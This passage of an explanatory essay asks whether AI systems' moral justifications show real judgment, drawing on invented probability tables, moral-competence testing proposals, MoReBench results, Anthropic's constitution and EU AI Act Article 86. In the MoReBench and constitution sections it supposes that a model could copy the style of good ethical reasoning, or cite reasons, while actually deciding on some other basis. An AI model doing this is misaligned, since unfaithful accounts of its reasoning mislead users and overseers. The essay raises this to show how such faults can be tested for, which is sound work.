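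The complaint is fair against anyone who rejects an AI system just because its workings are obscure and then trusts a doctor whose reasoning is equally obscure and whose record is worse. But there are reasons to ask different things of people and AI systems. If the nurse misjudges frightened patients, the harm is limited to her ward, whereas a popular AI system could repeat the same mistake in thousands of hospitals. The system is also far easier to test on a thousand variations of a case, so requiring such tests is not unfair.

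The need for reasons also depends on whether anyone else can answer for the decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor who gets an unexplained warning about a scan can order a biopsy and tell the patient why. If a system orders treatment by itself, there may be nobody who can tell the patient why.

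### How much should a good justification raise our confidence?

People can also reasonably treat the same justification as stronger evidence when it comes from a person than when it comes from a model. The following invented numbers show why. Suppose a hospital is considering 200 AI advisers, 100 with good judgment and 100 with poor judgment, and asks each to justify its advice about the man with the bad scan result. Sound justifications come from 95 of the good advisers and 85 of the poor ones, which have learned from the same textbooks. If the hospital picks one of those 180 advisers at random, the chance that its judgment is good is 95 in 180, or about 53%, compared with 50% before the hospital asked.

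It then uses a harder test, in which the advisers judge unfamiliar cases that differ from each other in one important way. This time 90 of the good advisers pass but only 30 of the poor ones, so an adviser that passes has a 75% chance of being good (90 out of 120).

| Result (invented numbers) | Good advisers, out of 100 | Poor advisers, out of 100 | Chance that the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|---|
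| Gives a sound justification | 95 | 85 | 53% |
| Gives no sound justification | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Passes the test on contrasting cases | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Fails the test on contrasting cases | 10 | 70 | 13% |

A sound justification is weak evidence that an adviser is good, however impressive it sounds, because poor advisers produce one nearly as often as good advisers do. A bad justification is stronger evidence and lowers the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to 25%. If the hospital already knows that an adviser has passed the test, and the two results are otherwise unrelated, a sound justification raises the chance only from 75% to 77%.

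The value of a pass also depends on how common good judgment is among advisers. If only one adviser in ten had it, passing the test would raise the chance that an adviser has good judgment from 10% to 25%, so the hospital would still be unwise to rely on that adviser. The hospital could run the test again with new cases. But a poor adviser might have passed because it always recommends waiting for relatives and that answer happened to score well on the first cases. If it also scores well on the new cases, a second pass proves very little.

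Now suppose the hospital is hiring nurses, and only 40 out of 100 poor candidates could give a sound justification, compared with 95 out of 100 good ones. Hearing a sound justification would raise the chance that a candidate is good from 50% to about 70%. The hospital could then fairly give a nurse more credit than an AI system for the same words.

No one knows the real percentages, and researchers would have to find out which advisers judge well before they could measure them. But language models do seem to produce good moral explanations easily. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* compared a language model's explanations of why certain acts were wrong with people's explanations. The model's were better, especially when the act harmed someone rather than merely breaking a convention. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* suggests that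 today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. If so, the hospital should start with an estimate above 50%. A sound justification would still raise that estimate only slightly unless poor advisers had trouble producing one.

### Testing whether a model responds to the right features

In 2026 Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for tests that would distinguish good judgment from answers that only sound good. UAB Reporter (2026) interviewed one of them, the philosopher Joshua May, who distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it bases them on morally relevant considerations. May doesn't think current systems are competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

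Models' training data includes most of the famous moral dilemmas and what people have written about them, so Haas and colleagues recommend testing models with questions that aren't in it. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also recommend asking the same question in different words and formats, because some models have given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* similarly found that very slight changes to the labels in a prompt could alter older models' moral preferences.

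The roadmap's most useful proposal is to change both details that matter and details that don't. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party, and whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Like the ward manager testing the nurse, a tester could vary the case of the man with the scan. A model's advice about waiting for his daughter shouldn't change if he is moved to a bed by the window, but it should change if he has a surgical consent form in front of him.

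Tests like these can detect memorised answers and sensitivity to irrelevant details without requiring the model to explain anything. They can also show that an important detail doesn't affect the model's answer, even if its explanation mentions that detail.

But the testers have to decide in advance which details matter. Everyone agrees that it makes no difference whether it is Monday or Tuesday, but families and doctors in different countries disagree about how much a relative's wishes should count when a patient has cancer. Haas and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that researchers around the world may need to develop separate tests for different cultures. A model could then give the same advice in two countries and pass the test in only one of them.

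Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that most existing tests present a ready-made scenario in which the morally important features already stand out. They add that these tests concentrate on the verdict and seldom check whether a model identifies when it needs more information. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also argue that testers rely too heavily on verdicts and should look at the quality and consistency of the reasoning.

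Rest's test lists considerations that a wise person would have to notice for herself, and a scenario that says a patient is alone and frightened has the same weakness. The tester could instead give the model two pages of ward notes which show that the patient has not eaten his lunch, has asked the same question three times and is due to see a surgeon at five. A good adviser would notice the repeated question and ask what the appointment was for.

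### Grading the reasoning itself

*MoReBench* (2025) grades how a model reasons about a dilemma without specifying which conclusion it should reach. Its developers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy and assembled 1,000 scenarios. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend cooked to show she cares. In others, an AI system has to act on its own, such as deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

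For each scenario, an expert listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and gave each a weight from +3 (critically important) to -3 (critically detrimental). A second expert reviewed the list. The lists contain 23,018 criteria in total, and an AI judge decides which of them a model's reasoning meets.

The developers tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful recommendations but only 48% of those about weighing competing considerations. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't identify the risk that students who relied on the tutor would think less for themselves and so play worse in tournaments. In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it should provide a balanced analysis and practical solutions, but didn't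 work any out. A reader who skimmed these answers might not notice what was missing, so checking them against a detailed list of criteria is better than asking whether a justification sounds good.

The developers also checked that the criteria didn't favour one side. For 30 dilemmas, they asked experts to write good arguments for opposite conclusions. Out of a maximum score of 1, the two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. These scores also suggest that a model can score well below 1 and still reason roughly as well as a philosopher limited to 500 words.

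*MoReBench* doesn't test whether the reasoning is faithful. For some commercial models, the judge saw only a system-generated summary of the reasoning. A model could score well by copying the style of a good ethics seminar and then give advice on some other basis.

The benchmark may also underrate models that judge well without writing much down. Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same family, and the developers suggest that the larger ones may do more of their reasoning implicitly. When they adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came first in most families. Without that adjustment, the benchmark in effect requires models to articulate their reasons, so an AI counterpart of the Dreyfus brothers' expert would score badly.

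In a further 150 examples, the developers told models to reason from a particular ethical theory. The models met about 66% of the criteria when they reasoned as followers of Immanuel Kant, who based ethics on duty, 65% as utilitarians, who judge acts by the happiness they produce, and 58% as Aristotelians. Arguing from whichever theory a user names is a useful skill, but the arguments don't show which considerations guide a model when the user names none.

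The two kinds of test therefore detect different faults. The criteria in *MoReBench* would expose an adviser that never considers the man's right to hear his own result. Changing the details of the case would expose one that discusses that right well but recommends waiting even when the man has asked to be told first.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic considers guiding a model by clear rules or by cultivating good judgment, and mostly chooses judgment. It compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom we trust to use their judgment without rigid checklists. Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", but it also sets a few limits that Claude should never cross.

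An earlier version of the constitution was a list of separate principles. Anthropic now thinks models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways, because otherwise they won't know what to do in new situations. It accepts that strict rules have some advantages, such as making a model more predictable.

This is close to Annas's view that learners need reasons to get beyond copying their teachers, and it has the same limitation. The reasons Anthropic gives Claude may well improve its judgment, but Claude could learn to repeat them fluently even if they had little effect on a particular decision. When Claude cites a reason, that is therefore not good evidence that the reason affected its decision. Anthropic would learn more by giving Claude cases in which a rule and the reason behind it support different actions.

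*Governing AI through character* criticises Anthropic on other grounds. Before Claude exercises any judgment, the company has chosen the principles, labels and thresholds that shape it. Claude may disagree openly or refuse a harmful request, but the company can classify other kinds of disagreement as a fault in the model. Decisions by Anthropic's staff may therefore partly explain why Claude gave a user certain advice. Claude may know nothing about those decisions, so the user would have to ask the company.

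### The right to an explanation in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use AI systems to explain some of their decisions. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation if an organisation relied on certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. There are exceptions, including where other EU or national laws restrict the right.

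The woman whose job application failed could therefore ask the company for an explanation. A letter written by the AI system might not be enough, because she might need to know that the system ranked 400 applicants and that a recruiter read only the top 50. The company is better placed than the system to provide that information. Article 86 doesn't specify how the company should establish which details in her application made the difference. If the company simply passes on the system's own account, it may give her a clear but false explanation. BEUC wants explanations that allow people to challenge decisions effectively. To do that, she would need to know what would have changed the result.

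As of December 2026, it is unclear how much she could do with this right. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, apart from certain listed provisions. Article 86 doesn't appear to be one of them, so the right seems to be in force. But the rules that classify recruitment systems and others like them as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that these rules were also due to start in August 2026 until an amendment postponed them in July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

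If the woman asked for an explanation now, the company might reply that the law doesn't yet classify its system as high-risk. She could answer that Article 86 already applies and that recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It is unclear which of them a court would agree with.
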